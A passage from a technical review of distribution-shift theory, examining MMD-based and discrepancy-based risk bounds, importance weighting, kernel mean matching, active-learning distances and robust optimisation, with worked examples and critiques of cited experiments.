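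The bounds were a poor guide to when to stop training, because they reached their minimum at a different point from the target error. They tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider three architectures too few to settle whether bounds can be used to select models. When they increased the resolution of the radiographs from 32 to 64 and 128 pixels a side, using a single seed, the error of ResNet50 seemed to fall, but the bound did not consistently fall with it.

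Some of the remaining looseness comes from the choice of γ. For the MMD and importance-weighting bounds, only seven values were tried, with none between 0.5 and 0.99. With a source error of 0.10, KL = 500 and 50,000 examples, the source part of the bound is 0.22 at γ = 0.5 and 0.16 at γ = 0.8.

### The smallest shift term that could work for the digits

The known proportions of the digit task show how large a shift term has to be. Each digit has two components, one plain and one with a photographic background. The change in any classifier's risk is the sum, over these 20 components, of the change in the component's weight times the risk on it. Since each risk lies between 0 and 1, the total change is at most the sum of the positive changes in weight. This sum is 5/12 ≈ 0.42 if the ten digits are equally common and MNIST and MNIST-M are the same size.

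A classifier reaches this limit if it ignores the digit and predicts "at most 4" for plain backgrounds and "at least 5" for photographic ones. It is wrong on 29% of source images, where plain backgrounds usually go with low digits, and on 71% of target images. The difference, 0.42, is therefore the smallest shift term that covers every classifier, and no choice of kernel could make a valid term smaller without excluding classifiers like this one.

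With a source error of 0.05, such a bound is 0.47, barely better than guessing. The actual change in risk is much smaller for a network that recognises digits. If its error is 0.02 on plain digits and 0.20 on digits with photographic backgrounds, its risk rises by only 0.015, because the overall share of photographic backgrounds differs by 1/12 between source and target. The importance-weighting bound can reflect this small change because it uses the network's own errors on each component. A shift term computed only from the inputs must also cover the classifier that relies on the background.

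### Exact weights amount to labelled target data

Breitholtz and Johansson calculated the importance weights from how they had built the tasks, rather than estimating them, and treated them as exact. This makes the weighted bound in the X-ray task much less surprising than it looks, because the target contains no CheXpert images. Those images therefore get a weight of 0, and every ChestX-ray14 image in the source gets a weight of 11.

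The weighted source error is then the error on about 22,400 labelled images from the target distribution. The sampling term is consistent with this. If 30% of the source is used for the prior, 172,250 examples remain for evaluation. Dividing that number by 10.97, the largest weight before rounding, gives 15,700, which is the number of ChestX-ray14 images among the remaining examples. The importance-weighting bound is therefore the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for those 15,700 labelled target images. Anyone with such a sample could test the network on it directly.

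In the digit task, the weights vary by digit and background, so the weighting does more than pick out target examples. But someone with only the images and binary labels would have to estimate the density ratio, and Breitholtz and Johansson note that even small errors in the weights could have large effects on the bound. They add that common benchmarks, such as adapting from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, have no overlap in pixel space. Importance weighting fails without overlap, and they suggest the MMD bound as the most promising alternative, provided its assumption about the loss holds.

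### Gaps in the MMD calculation

Breitholtz and Johansson computed the MMD on raw pixels with the linear-time estimator, averaged it over ten random shuffles, and took the largest value over several bandwidths. This maximum is cautious because it covers a loss function of norm at most 1 for any of the kernels. However, they left out the sampling correction, which would have added 0.037 for a Gaussian kernel and 50,000 images in each sample. The theorem behind that correction covers the biased estimator, not the linear-time one.

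The assumption about the loss matters more. The corollary requires only that some function in the RKHS be at least as large as the loss everywhere. On a bounded set of inputs, a Gaussian RKHS always contains a function above 1, so every 0–1 loss meets this condition. But the proof replaces the change in risk with the MMD. That step requires the loss itself, up to an additive constant, to be in the RKHS with norm at most 1.

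The grid of odd and even points shows that the weaker condition is not enough. On this grid, a model's risk rises from 0 on the source to 1 on the target, while the MMD is 0.014. Moving 1% of the source weight onto the target points makes the two distributions overlap. This raises the source risk to 0.01 and leaves the MMD at about 0.014. With unlimited data, the corollary would then limit the target risk to about 0.024, but the target risk is 1.

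The random noise in the weights helps somewhat. The loss of a single hard classifier jumps, which no function in the RKHS of a continuous kernel can do. The average loss over ρ is the share of noisy networks that are wrong at x, and this share can change gradually from one image to the next. One could apply the central inequality to this average by multiplying the MMD by the average's norm. But the norm depends on the labels of all possible images, including those in the target. The computed MMD bounds are therefore not guarantees, and they would be larger if the norm were above 1.

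### Bounds from a classifier trained to disagree

A different shift term appears in work by Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, who computed bounds on 11 image benchmarks covering objects, satellite photographs and medicine. For a trained model h and another classifier h′, the disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h')=R_T(h,h')-R_S(h,h'),$$

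the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. If f gives the true labels, the target risk of h is exactly $R_S(h)+\Delta(h,f)$.

Since f is unknown on the target, the method trains a critic h′ to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. The bound holds if the true labels are no worse for h than the critic, meaning that Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, h′). Unlike the discrepancy distance, Δ(h, h′) is specific to the model h that we want to use. Training the critic requires no target labels.

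The assumption plays the role that the norm of the loss function plays in an MMD bound. With two classes, an unrestricted critic could disagree with h on any set of inputs, and the largest discrepancy would be the total variation between source and target. This is 0.42 in the digit task, as before, and 0.91 in the X-ray task if no image could belong to both collections. The critic must therefore come from a restricted class, but a class that is too restricted may not capture how the true labels differ from h.

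Because the assumption can fail, Rosenfeld and Garg report coverage, the fraction of cases in which the bound was at least as large as the error, and the average gap between the bound and the error. *ODD* (2025) uses the same image benchmarks and adds a set of online comments, with features from deep networks as inputs. It changes the critic's objective so that the critic has to disagree with the model only where the target does not overlap with the source.

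Training the critic also introduces error. Counting disagreements gives no gradient, so the critic is trained to maximise a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that maximising the substitutes in use need not maximise the discrepancy itself. If the trained critic disagrees too little, the bound is too low. The paper proposes a new substitute and tests it on detecting harmful shifts in heart-disease records with five severity levels. The new substitute detected these shifts better than an existing one at every sample size, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The two substitutes are equivalent when there are only two classes.

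### The MMD as a predictor of lost accuracy

The MMD could still be a good predictor of lost accuracy even when it gives no useful guarantee. If accuracy falls more between datasets with a larger MMD, a regression on past cases can estimate the drop for a new target. The regression slope takes the place of the unknown norm, but it is an average over the cases that had labels, so accuracy on a new target can fall further than the regression predicts.

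*Domain Divergences* (2020) trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on text from one domain, tested it on the others, and correlated the drop in performance with 12 measures of distance between domains. The tasks were tagging parts of speech and recognising names, with eight domains each, and classifying the sentiment of reviews in five categories. The study computed the MMD between the model's representations of 1,000 randomly chosen sentences.

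| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| MMD, Laplacian kernel | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| MMD, energy kernel | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that separates the domains | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

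All the correlations in the table are positive, but none of the MMDs predicts well on every task. For recognising names, the correlation ranges from 0.22 to 0.50 depending on the kernel, and the best kernel for this task is among the worst for tagging parts of speech. Someone without target labels would not know which kernel to pick. Comparing word frequencies, which needs no neural network, does about as well as the best MMD on two tasks and better on sentiment.

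Results on medical images are similarly mixed. *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) compares sets of images by their radiomic features, which are numerical descriptions of texture, brightness and shape. The paper tests whether a larger distance goes with worse performance on later tasks, using images from models that translate one type of scan into another. The standard version of the measure compares means and covariances. When the study used a Gaussian-kernel MMD instead, the correlation was near zero or had the wrong sign on all but one task. The paper suggests that the kernel may have needed more tuning.

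Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, trained networks to outline the left ventricle in heart ultrasound images from five datasets and tested them on six. They scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is 1 for perfect overlap with the expert's outline and 0 for none. They compared five distance measures with the average Dice coefficient for each of 15 pairs of datasets. Dice coefficients tended to be lower when the squared MMD was larger, and this correlation was stronger for features of the segmentation network than for features learned without the segmentation task. On the segmentation features, an average of one-dimensional Wasserstein distances correlated more strongly with the Dice coefficient than the MMD did, with a correlation of −0.94.

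The fifteen pairs are not independent because they come from only six datasets. Leaving out one dataset, CAMUS, substantially weakened the relationship for the learned features and for several sets of handcrafted ones. The MMD values also come from different kernels, because Elyasi and colleagues used the median rule to set the bandwidth separately for each pair. Averaging the two directions hides a large asymmetry. A network trained on CAMUS scored 0.51 on the EchoNet-Dynamic dataset, while one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS.

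Some of the shift came from how the images were framed. Cropping every image to the fan-shaped area of the scan and resizing it without distortion raised one transfer score from 0.30 to 0.78. A simple classifier could still tell the datasets apart after this step, with a balanced accuracy of up to 97%, so the ease of distinguishing datasets was a poor indicator of how badly a model would transfer between them.

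In the same study, Elyasi and colleagues also trained one network on the pooled images of all five datasets, with CAMUS supplying 7.5% of the images. It scored 0.934 on CAMUS, almost the same as the network trained on CAMUS alone, while the best network trained on any other single dataset scored 0.81. By the formula for mixtures, the MMD between the pool and CAMUS is only 7.5% smaller than it would be if the pool contained just the other four datasets, for any fixed kernel. The study didn't train a network on those four alone, so some of the gain may come from their variety. But a small share of target data can change what a network learns far more than it changes the distance between the distributions.

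### Prompts to large language models

The closest evidence for current language models uses measures other than the MMD. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided users' prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models by time, user type and location. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 subsets, which gave 81 models, and evaluated them in 192 combinations of training and test prompts.

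For each combination, they compared the model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They measured shift mainly with MAUVE, which uses a language model's representations to compare two sets of texts and is close to 1 when the sets are alike.

| Type of shift | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
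| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shift and the loss rate both grew as the time between training and test prompts increased. Across the three types of shift, however, MAUVE was a poor predictor of the loss rate. The shift between types of user was smaller than the shift over time, yet the loss rate was about twice as high. The shift between locations was by far the largest, but the loss rate was almost the same as for types of user.

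Part of this mismatch comes from the oracles. For user types and locations, the oracle trained only on prompts from the test group, but for time it trained on a mixture of all the months up to and including the test month. If the test month is the sixth, only about a sixth of the oracle's prompts are from that month, and most of the others are from months that the ordinary model may also have trained on. This makes the two models more alike, which lowers the loss rate whatever the size of the shift.

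An MMD on the same representations would have the same problem, since a distance between training and test prompts does not depend on which oracle the model is compared with. Testing the MMD as a predictor for these models would require measuring each model's drop in quality on the same scale for all types of shift.

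## Experiments that make the MMD small on purpose

If the target risk is at most the source risk plus a shift term and terms outside our control, then reducing the shift term lowers this upper bound, and hopefully the target risk too. The shift term depends on which examples people label, how much weight each example gets in training, and which features the model uses. Researchers have tried changing all three to make the MMD smaller.

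Lowering an upper bound need not lower the quantity it limits. Suppose a model has a source risk of 0.10, a shift term of 0.40 and a target risk of 0.15. The bound is the sum of the first two, 0.50, which is 0.35 above the target risk. If a change in training lowers the shift term to 0.20 and raises the source risk to 0.12, the bound falls to 0.32, but the target risk could still rise from 0.15 to 0.32. Minimising a bound works when the gap between the bound and the risk stays roughly the same across the choices being compared, and only experiments can show whether it does.

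The same reasoning is still in use. During training, the forecasting system *Dynamic TMoE* adds a new subnetwork when the squared MMD between an earlier window of data and the current one exceeds the average of its recent values by a set number of standard deviations. But this rule does not closely follow the MMD bound meant to justify it. If the squared MMD rises at a constant rate, the threshold rises too, and with a margin of two standard deviations and ten or more recent values, the system never adds a subnetwork even though the bound keeps growing. The system reduced the mean squared error by 10.4% on average over nine benchmarks, but it also has several kinds of subnetwork and a memory for choosing between them, so this result is weak evidence of how much the MMD contributed.

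### Three distances from one matrix

The clearest test of the reasoning comes from active learning, where Viering and colleagues compared three shift terms that are all functions of the same eigenvalues. As before, for the squared loss with a linear model $w\cdot x$ and labels $v\cdot x$, the change in risk is $u^\top M u$, where $u=w-v$ and M is the difference between the averages of $xx^\top$ under target and source. Let $\nu_i$ be the eigenvalues of M and $u_i$ the component of u along the i-th eigenvector. Then

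$$R_T(h)-R_S(h)=\sum_i \nu_i u_i^2,\qquad \sum_i u_i^2\le 4\Lambda^2 .$$

The limit 4Λ² holds because w and v both have norm at most Λ. An eigenvalue is positive if the target inputs are more spread out around zero than the source inputs along its eigenvector, and negative if they are less spread out.

The discrepancy distance is the largest change in risk that any permitted $u$ can produce. To reach it, $u$ must point along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, so the distance is $4\Lambda^2\max_i|\nu_i|$.

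For the MMD, the squared-kernel theorem requires the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$ and a loss function of norm at most 4Λ². We can represent an input x by the matrix $xx^\top$, because the entrywise products of $xx^\top$ and $yy^\top$ sum to $(x\cdot y)^2$. The mean embedding of a distribution is then the average of $xx^\top$, and the difference between the two embeddings is M. The MMD is the length of M, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because M is symmetric, this equals the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so the shift term is $4\Lambda^2\sqrt{\sum_i\nu_i^2}$.

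Viering and colleagues added a third quantity, the nuclear discrepancy $4\Lambda^2\sum_i|\nu_i|$, named after the nuclear norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. For any set of numbers, the largest absolute value is at most the square root of the sum of squares, which is at most the sum of absolute values, so the discrepancy distance always gives the tightest of the three bounds and the nuclear discrepancy the loosest.

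The three can still disagree about which labelled set is best. The table compares three possible sets, with the distances in units of 4Λ².

| Eigenvalues | Discrepancy distance | MMD | Nuclear discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 0.25, −0.25, 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.36, −0.1, 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

The set in the top row has the lowest MMD, the set in the middle row has the lowest discrepancy distance, and the set in the bottom row has the lowest nuclear discrepancy.

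The formulas also hold for other kernels if we replace x with k(x, ·). Even if the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, we can compute the non-zero eigenvalues $\nu_i$ from the kernel matrix of the pool. If m of the pool's n examples are labelled, we multiply the column of each labelled example by 1/n − 1/m and every other column by 1/n. The $\nu_i$ are the non-zero eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

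### Choosing which examples to label

Viering and colleagues ran the comparison on 12 datasets with up to 1,000 examples each and between 2 and 60 features. In each run, 65% of the data formed the pool and the rest was a test set. The algorithm started with no labels and, at each step, added the unlabelled example that minimised the distance between the labelled set and the pool. After each of the 50 additions, they trained a kernel ridge regression model on the labelled examples and measured its mean squared error on the test set. The distances do not depend on labels, so the algorithm could have chosen all 50 examples before anyone labelled one.

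The main experiment used artificial labels that the model class could fit exactly. Viering and colleagues created them by training a model on the whole dataset and using its outputs as the labels. These labels remove the misfit terms from all three bounds. Another experiment used the real labels, which were −1 or 1.

They repeated the experiments 100 times and used a t-test at the 5% level to compare the methods after every five queries. This gives ten comparisons per dataset and 120 in all. A win means that the method named first had a significantly lower error.

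| Comparison | Labels the class can fit: wins / ties / losses | Real labels: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy distance against MMD | 2 / 47 / 71 | 8 / 81 / 31 |
| Nuclear discrepancy against discrepancy distance | 91 / 29 / 0 | 33 / 78 / 9 |
| Nuclear discrepancy against MMD | 75 / 43 / 2 | 26 / 81 / 13 |

When the class could fit the labels, the tighter the bound, the worse the method performed. On one dataset, ringnorm, minimising the discrepancy distance did worse than choosing examples at random. The ten comparisons on each dataset come from the same runs, so the count of 120 overstates the independent evidence. But the nuclear discrepancy beat the MMD in all ten comparisons on five of the datasets, which is hard to explain by chance.

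With real labels the order was the same but the differences were weaker. The errors varied more between runs, so more comparisons ended in ties. Eight of the nuclear discrepancy's 13 losses to the MMD came from ringnorm, where it had won all ten comparisons when the labels were artificial. The algorithm ignores the misfit terms, and with real labels these are no longer zero. Viering and colleagues write that they do not fully understand the results in this case.

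The bounds were useless as guarantees. With real labels and the penalties in these experiments, 4Λ² ranges from about 100 to 4,000, so an eigenvalue of only 0.01 makes the shift term at least 1, which is the squared loss of predicting 0 for every input. But 4Λ² is the same for every possible query, so it doesn't affect which example the algorithm chooses.

### Why the loosest bound chose best

Viering and colleagues explain the result by how likely each bound's worst case is. For the discrepancy distance, the worst case is an error u that points exactly along one eigenvector, which almost never happens. The MMD covers all the directions but gives extra weight to large eigenvalues by squaring them. In the nuclear discrepancy, reducing a small eigenvalue by 0.1 has the same effect as reducing a large one by 0.1.

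Because the labels were artificial, the function f was known, and they could measure how much each eigenvalue contributed to the error. They did this for examples chosen at random and report that the other selection methods gave similar results. The largest eigenvalue often contributed almost nothing. On ringnorm after ten queries, most of the error came from the eigenvalues ranked 50th to 650th by size. In such cases, choosing queries to reduce the largest eigenvalue addresses only a minor source of error.

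They also prove that if u is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius 2Λ, the average change in risk is at most $\tfrac43\Lambda^2\sum_i|\nu_i|$, which is proportional to the nuclear discrepancy. For the eigenvalues 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, this bound is 0.8Λ².

This argument is weaker than the measurements. The proof replaces each eigenvalue by its absolute value, so a fall in risk along one direction cannot offset a rise along another. Without that step, the average change in risk is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. For a Gaussian kernel, that sum is always zero, because it equals the average of k(x, x) over the pool minus its average over the labelled examples, and k(x, x) is 1 everywhere. So if all errors u were equally likely, the average change in risk would be zero whichever examples people labelled. For a given pool, the root-mean-square change would be proportional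 to $\sqrt{\sum_i\nu_i^2}$. That assumption therefore supports the MMD better than the nuclear discrepancy.

In practice the errors are not equally likely, as Viering and colleagues acknowledge, because training produces h. Fitting the labelled examples removes errors in the directions that those examples cover well and leaves errors in other directions. A good selection rule has to predict which errors will remain, but none of the three formulas accounts for training.

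### Reweighting examples by kernel mean matching

When the source examples already have labels, we can make the MMD smaller by giving them unequal weights. Kernel mean matching chooses a weight $\beta_i$ for each of m source inputs $x_i$ so that their weighted embedding is as close as possible to the embedding of n target inputs $y_j$:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\Big\lVert\frac1m\sum_i\beta_i\,k(x_i,\cdot)-\frac1n\sum_j k(y_j,\cdot)\Big\rVert\qquad\text{with } 0\le\beta_i\le B .$$

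Another constraint usually keeps the average weight close to 1. Squaring the norm makes the problem a convex quadratic programme, like the one for choosing mixture weights but with one unknown per example. If half of the source inputs are at 0 and half at 1, while a quarter of the target inputs are at 0 and the rest at 1, then weighting the source inputs at 0 by 0.5 and those at 1 by 1.5 brings the MMD to zero. Training then minimises the weighted loss.

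Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, proved bounds on how accurately such weights estimate the target average of any outcome that lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies the covariate shift assumption. They suggest, for example, ranking existing classifiers, with each classifier's loss as the outcome. The weighted average of the source losses $Z_i$ then estimates that classifier's target risk.

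The proof assumes that the target density is at most B times the source density everywhere. The true density ratio then satisfies the programme's constraints, so the programme's smallest MMD is no larger than the MMD with the true ratio as weights, which comes only from sampling error. By the triangle inequality, the embeddings of the source sample under the two sets of weights differ by at most twice that second MMD. Taking the inner product with the expected loss g shows that the two weighted averages of g differ by at most $2\lVert g\rVert$ times the sampling error. This bound holds even if the chosen weights are not close to the true ratio.

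If g lies in the RKHS, the result is

$$\Big|\frac1m\sum_i\hat\beta_iZ_i-R_T(h)\Big|\;\le\;\big(1+2\sqrt\kappa\,\lVert g\rVert\big)\sqrt{2\Big(\frac{B^2}{m}+\frac1n\Big)\log\frac6\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. As in the importance-weighting bound, the shift enters only through the limit on the weights, so all the error shrinks as the samples grow. With ‖g‖ = 1, κ = 1, 10,000 examples on each side and 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.21 for B = 2. For B = 11, the largest density ratio in the digit and X-ray tasks of Breitholtz and Johansson, the limit is 1.03, which is vacuous. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about a million examples on each side.

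Yu and Szepesvári call the assumption that g lies in the RKHS nearly impossible, and they also study what happens without it. If RKHS functions of norm R can approximate g with an error of order $R^{-\theta/2}$, the error of the estimate shrinks like $n^{-\theta/(2(\theta+2))}$ when both samples have size n. A larger θ means that g is easier to approximate. For θ = 2, a hundredfold increase in data reduces the estimate's error by a factor of about 3, compared with 10 if g were in the RKHS. For a Gaussian kernel and a g that is not infinitely differentiable, they can prove only that the error shrinks like a power of 1/log n. If that power is 1, halving the error means roughly squaring the number of examples.

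They also compare kernel mean matching with a plug-in method, which fits a regression function to the source data and averages its predictions over the target inputs. For θ = 2, the plug-in bound shrinks as $m^{-0.15}$ in the number of source examples, compared with $m^{-0.25}$ for kernel mean matching. They conclude that kernel mean matching is superior, but both rates are upper bounds, and a method with the looser bound can still have the smaller error, as the active-learning experiments showed. The paper contains no experiments.

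The theorem covers a model fixed beforehand. If the model also trains on the same weighted examples, its losses on them are lower than on new data, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem is therefore about evaluating models and does not establish whether reweighting improves them.

### Distances fitted to the model class

Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2019), in *Adaptation Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, object that the MMD ignores both the loss and the class of models. They prefer weights that minimise the discrepancy distance, as in an earlier method by Cortes and Mohri. With labels that the model class can fit exactly, the theory guarantees that

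$$\rho\,\lVert h^*-h_q\rVert^2\;\le\;\text{discrepancy distance},$$

where $h_q$ is the model trained on the weighted source, $h^*$ is the model that training on labelled target data would produce, and ρ is the strength of the penalty on the norm. This limits how far the trained model is from the one we want, but the limit can be very loose. With a discrepancy distance of 0.04, ρ = 0.01 and κ = 1, the predictions of the two models can differ by up to 2.

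Cortes and colleagues consider even the discrepancy distance too cautious, because it is a maximum over all pairs of models in the class, including pairs that would never come up in training. Their method considers only labelling functions that fit the weighted source data to within a chosen error r. For each model h, it calculates the highest and lowest target loss that h would have if one of these functions supplied the labels, and estimates the target loss as their midpoint. If the losses range from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimate is 0.3. Training minimises this estimate plus the norm penalty. The method is equivalent to reweighting the source examples with weights that change with h and may be negative.

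The experiments tested the methods with linear ridge regression on product reviews from four categories and images from four collections, giving 12 source–target pairs for each kind of data. For reviews, each training set had 700 labelled source examples, 700 unlabelled target examples and 50 labelled target examples. The new method used the 50 labelled target examples to choose r, while the reweighting methods added them to the training set. The table shows the mean squared error relative to training on the source without weights, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

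| Method | Reviews: relative error | Pairs improved | Images: relative error | Pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel mean matching | 2.17–3.43 | 0 of 12 | 0.83–3.87 | 5 of 12 |
| Discrepancy distance | 0.99–1.46 | 1 of 12 | 0.95–1.01 | 7 of 12 |
| Generalised discrepancy | 0.57–1.03 | 11 of 12 | 0.90–1.02 | 6 of 12 |
| Training on labelled target data | 0.37–0.74 | 12 of 12 | 0.76–0.99 | 12 of 12 |

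On the reviews, the distances fitted to the model class did much better than kernel mean matching, which at least doubled the error on every pair. However, minimising the discrepancy distance gave a worse model than plain training did on 11 of the 12 pairs. Only the generalised discrepancy gave consistent gains, and its tuning used target labels. On images the differences were smaller, and kernel mean matching beat the generalised discrepancy on four pairs.

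The generalised discrepancy also did well on simulated data from a robot arm, with 200 training examples per domain. When the labelling functions of source and target were both nearly linear, all the methods performed about equally. When the two functions differed, which goes beyond covariate shift, only the generalised discrepancy adapted reasonably well.

The bandwidth is unlikely to explain the poor results of kernel mean matching, because Cortes and colleagues chose it from a wide range using the test set, which should have favoured the method. A more likely cause is the cap on the weights, which they set to the recommended B = 1,000. The reviews data has about 750 training examples, so if the weights average 1, this cap would allow a single example to carry all the weight. Larger weights increase the sampling error of a weighted average. With B = 1,000 and samples of this size, Yu and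 Szepesvári's theorem gives an error bound above 300 for an outcome between 0 and 1.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Minimising the discrepancy distance usually worked better than minimising the MMD in the reweighting experiments and usually worse in active learning, but the two sets of experiments used different kernels for the MMD. In active learning, Viering and colleagues used the squared kernel, which matches the loss and the model and so answers the objection that the MMD ignores both. In reweighting, Cortes and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel with linear models, for which the squared-kernel theorem gives $(x\cdot y)^2$. With $(x\cdot y)^2$, reweighting by the MMD would minimise the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and the largest absolute value among those same eigenvalues determines the discrepancy distance.

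An active learner with 50 queries gives every labelled example the same weight, so no single example can dominate the training. Reweighting, by contrast, can lower the distance by concentrating the weight on a few examples, which increases the variance of the trained model. None of the three distances includes this increase, so the two studies do not show which distance is better for reweighting. A fair test would apply all three to the same eigenvalues, under the same limit on the weights. Viering and colleagues expect that their choice of bandwidth would improve MMD reweighting and consider the nuclear discrepancy promising for domain adaptation, but minimising it over weights is a harder optimisation problem, which they left for future work.

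### Matching features in deep networks

Deep learning methods usually leave the examples as they are and change the features. A well-known example is the deep adaptation network that Long and colleagues proposed in 2015. It minimises

$$\text{source loss}+c\sum_{\text{layers}}\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{source features},\text{target features}),$$

where the sum runs over the last few layers and the kernel is a weighted average of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. In one standard test, which transfers from Amazon's product photographs to webcam pictures of the same kinds of object, the method raised accuracy from about 62% to about 69%.

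A network can reduce the MMD penalty without improving on the target. Matching can pair up the wrong classes, as the earlier example with two equally good feature maps showed. An even simpler way is to shrink the features. Suppose a feature follows N(0, 1) in the source and N(1, 1) in the target, and the penalty uses a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. The MMD is 0.42. If the network multiplies the feature by 0.1, the MMD falls to 0.10, as it would with a bandwidth of 10. The final layer can multiply its weights by 10 to compensate, so every prediction, and therefore the target risk, stays the same. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance at every training step prevents this, because the bandwidth then shrinks with the features.

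The choice of estimator also matters, because training computes the MMD on small batches. With batches of 32 from the same normal distribution and a bandwidth of 1, the self-pairs raise the biased estimate of the squared MMD by 0.026 on average. A network trained to minimise the biased estimate can reduce this excess by making all its features more alike, which does not bring source and target closer together and may make the classes harder to separate. Unbiased estimators do not create this incentive.

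Comparisons with plain training also depend on how researchers choose the weight c. Tuning c on source validation data tends to give a small value, because the penalty can worsen the fit to the source. The impossibility results show that no method can always choose c well from unlabelled target inputs. If researchers tune c on target labels, the reported gain depends partly on information that a real user may not have.

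A method's gain over plain training can shrink when both get the same tuning. In DomainBed, a benchmark from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and tuning budget, and none beat plain training by more than about one percentage point on average. DomainBed tests domain generalisation, where no target inputs are available during training, so the method that penalised the MMD between features could only match the training domains to one another. This makes the result weaker evidence about methods like the deep adaptation network, which match source features to target features.

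### Training against every distribution in an MMD ball

Instead of bringing the source closer to one particular target, we can train a model to do well on every distribution near the source. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model whose worst risk over a set of distributions is lowest. If the set is an MMD ball of radius r around the training sample $\hat S$, the problem is

$$\min_h\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{MMD}(Q,\hat S)\le r}R_Q(h).$$

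For example, suppose 95% of the data come from N(0, 1) and 5% from N(3, 1). Model A has a risk of 0.05 on the common group and 0.30 on the rare one, while model B has risks of 0.06 and 0.15. Ordinary training selects A, because its average risk is 0.0625 and B's is 0.0645. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, an MMD ball of radius 0.095 includes mixtures in which the rare group's share rises to 15%. At that share, A's risk is 0.0875 and B's is 0.0735, so robust training would select B if the ball contained only mixtures of these two groups. The full ball also contains many other distributions, and either model may have a higher risk on some of them.

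If a model's loss function g lies in the RKHS, the central inequality bounds the model's worst-case risk by the training error plus r‖g‖. Robust training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the norm of the loss function, so it favours models whose loss changes slowly with the input.

Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the worst case to prove a bound that depends on only one model in the class. Let P be the distribution that the model will face, $\hat h$ the model that robust training selects, and $h^*$ the best model for P, with loss function $g^*$. If P lies in the ball, then

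$$R_P(\hat h)\;\le\;\max_Q R_Q(\hat h)\;\le\;\max_Q R_Q(h^*)\;\le\;R_P(h^*)+2r\lVert g^*\rVert .$$

The first step holds because P is one of the distributions in the ball, and the second because $\hat h$ has the lowest worst-case risk. Zeng and Lam's general theorem uses these two steps for any set of distributions. For an MMD ball, the last step follows from the central inequality, since any two distributions in the ball are at most 2r apart.

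Only the loss function of the best model needs a small norm. The other models can have arbitrarily rough loss functions, because any harmful roughness near the sample already raises their worst-case risk. By contrast, bounds in ordinary learning theory usually have to control the sampling error of all the models at once, and they grow as the class becomes richer.

Here each Q is a distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. For squared loss and labels between 0 and 1, we can use the joint kernel $(k(x,x')+yy')^2$ from the discussion of changing labels. With this kernel, the norm of $g^*$ is at most $\lVert h^*\rVert^2+1$. If k is Gaussian and the sample has 10,000 examples, a ball of radius 0.055 contains the true distribution with 95% confidence. If $\lVert h^*\rVert=1$ as well, the risk of the selected model is at most 0.22 above the best possible, however many models the class contains.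 Zeng and Lam also note that robust training has lowered average performance in some experiments but not all.

The chain of inequalities also holds for a shifted target T if the ball contains T, so the radius must cover the sampling error plus the joint MMD between source and target. On the grid where source and target labels are opposite, the joint MMD is 1.21, so the bound adds at least 2.4 to the best possible risk and is vacuous. The MMD between the inputs alone is only 0.014. A radius based on that number would leave the target outside the ball, and no one could detect the mistake from the unlabelled data. Choosing a safe radius therefore requires labelled target examples or an assumption about how much the labels can change.
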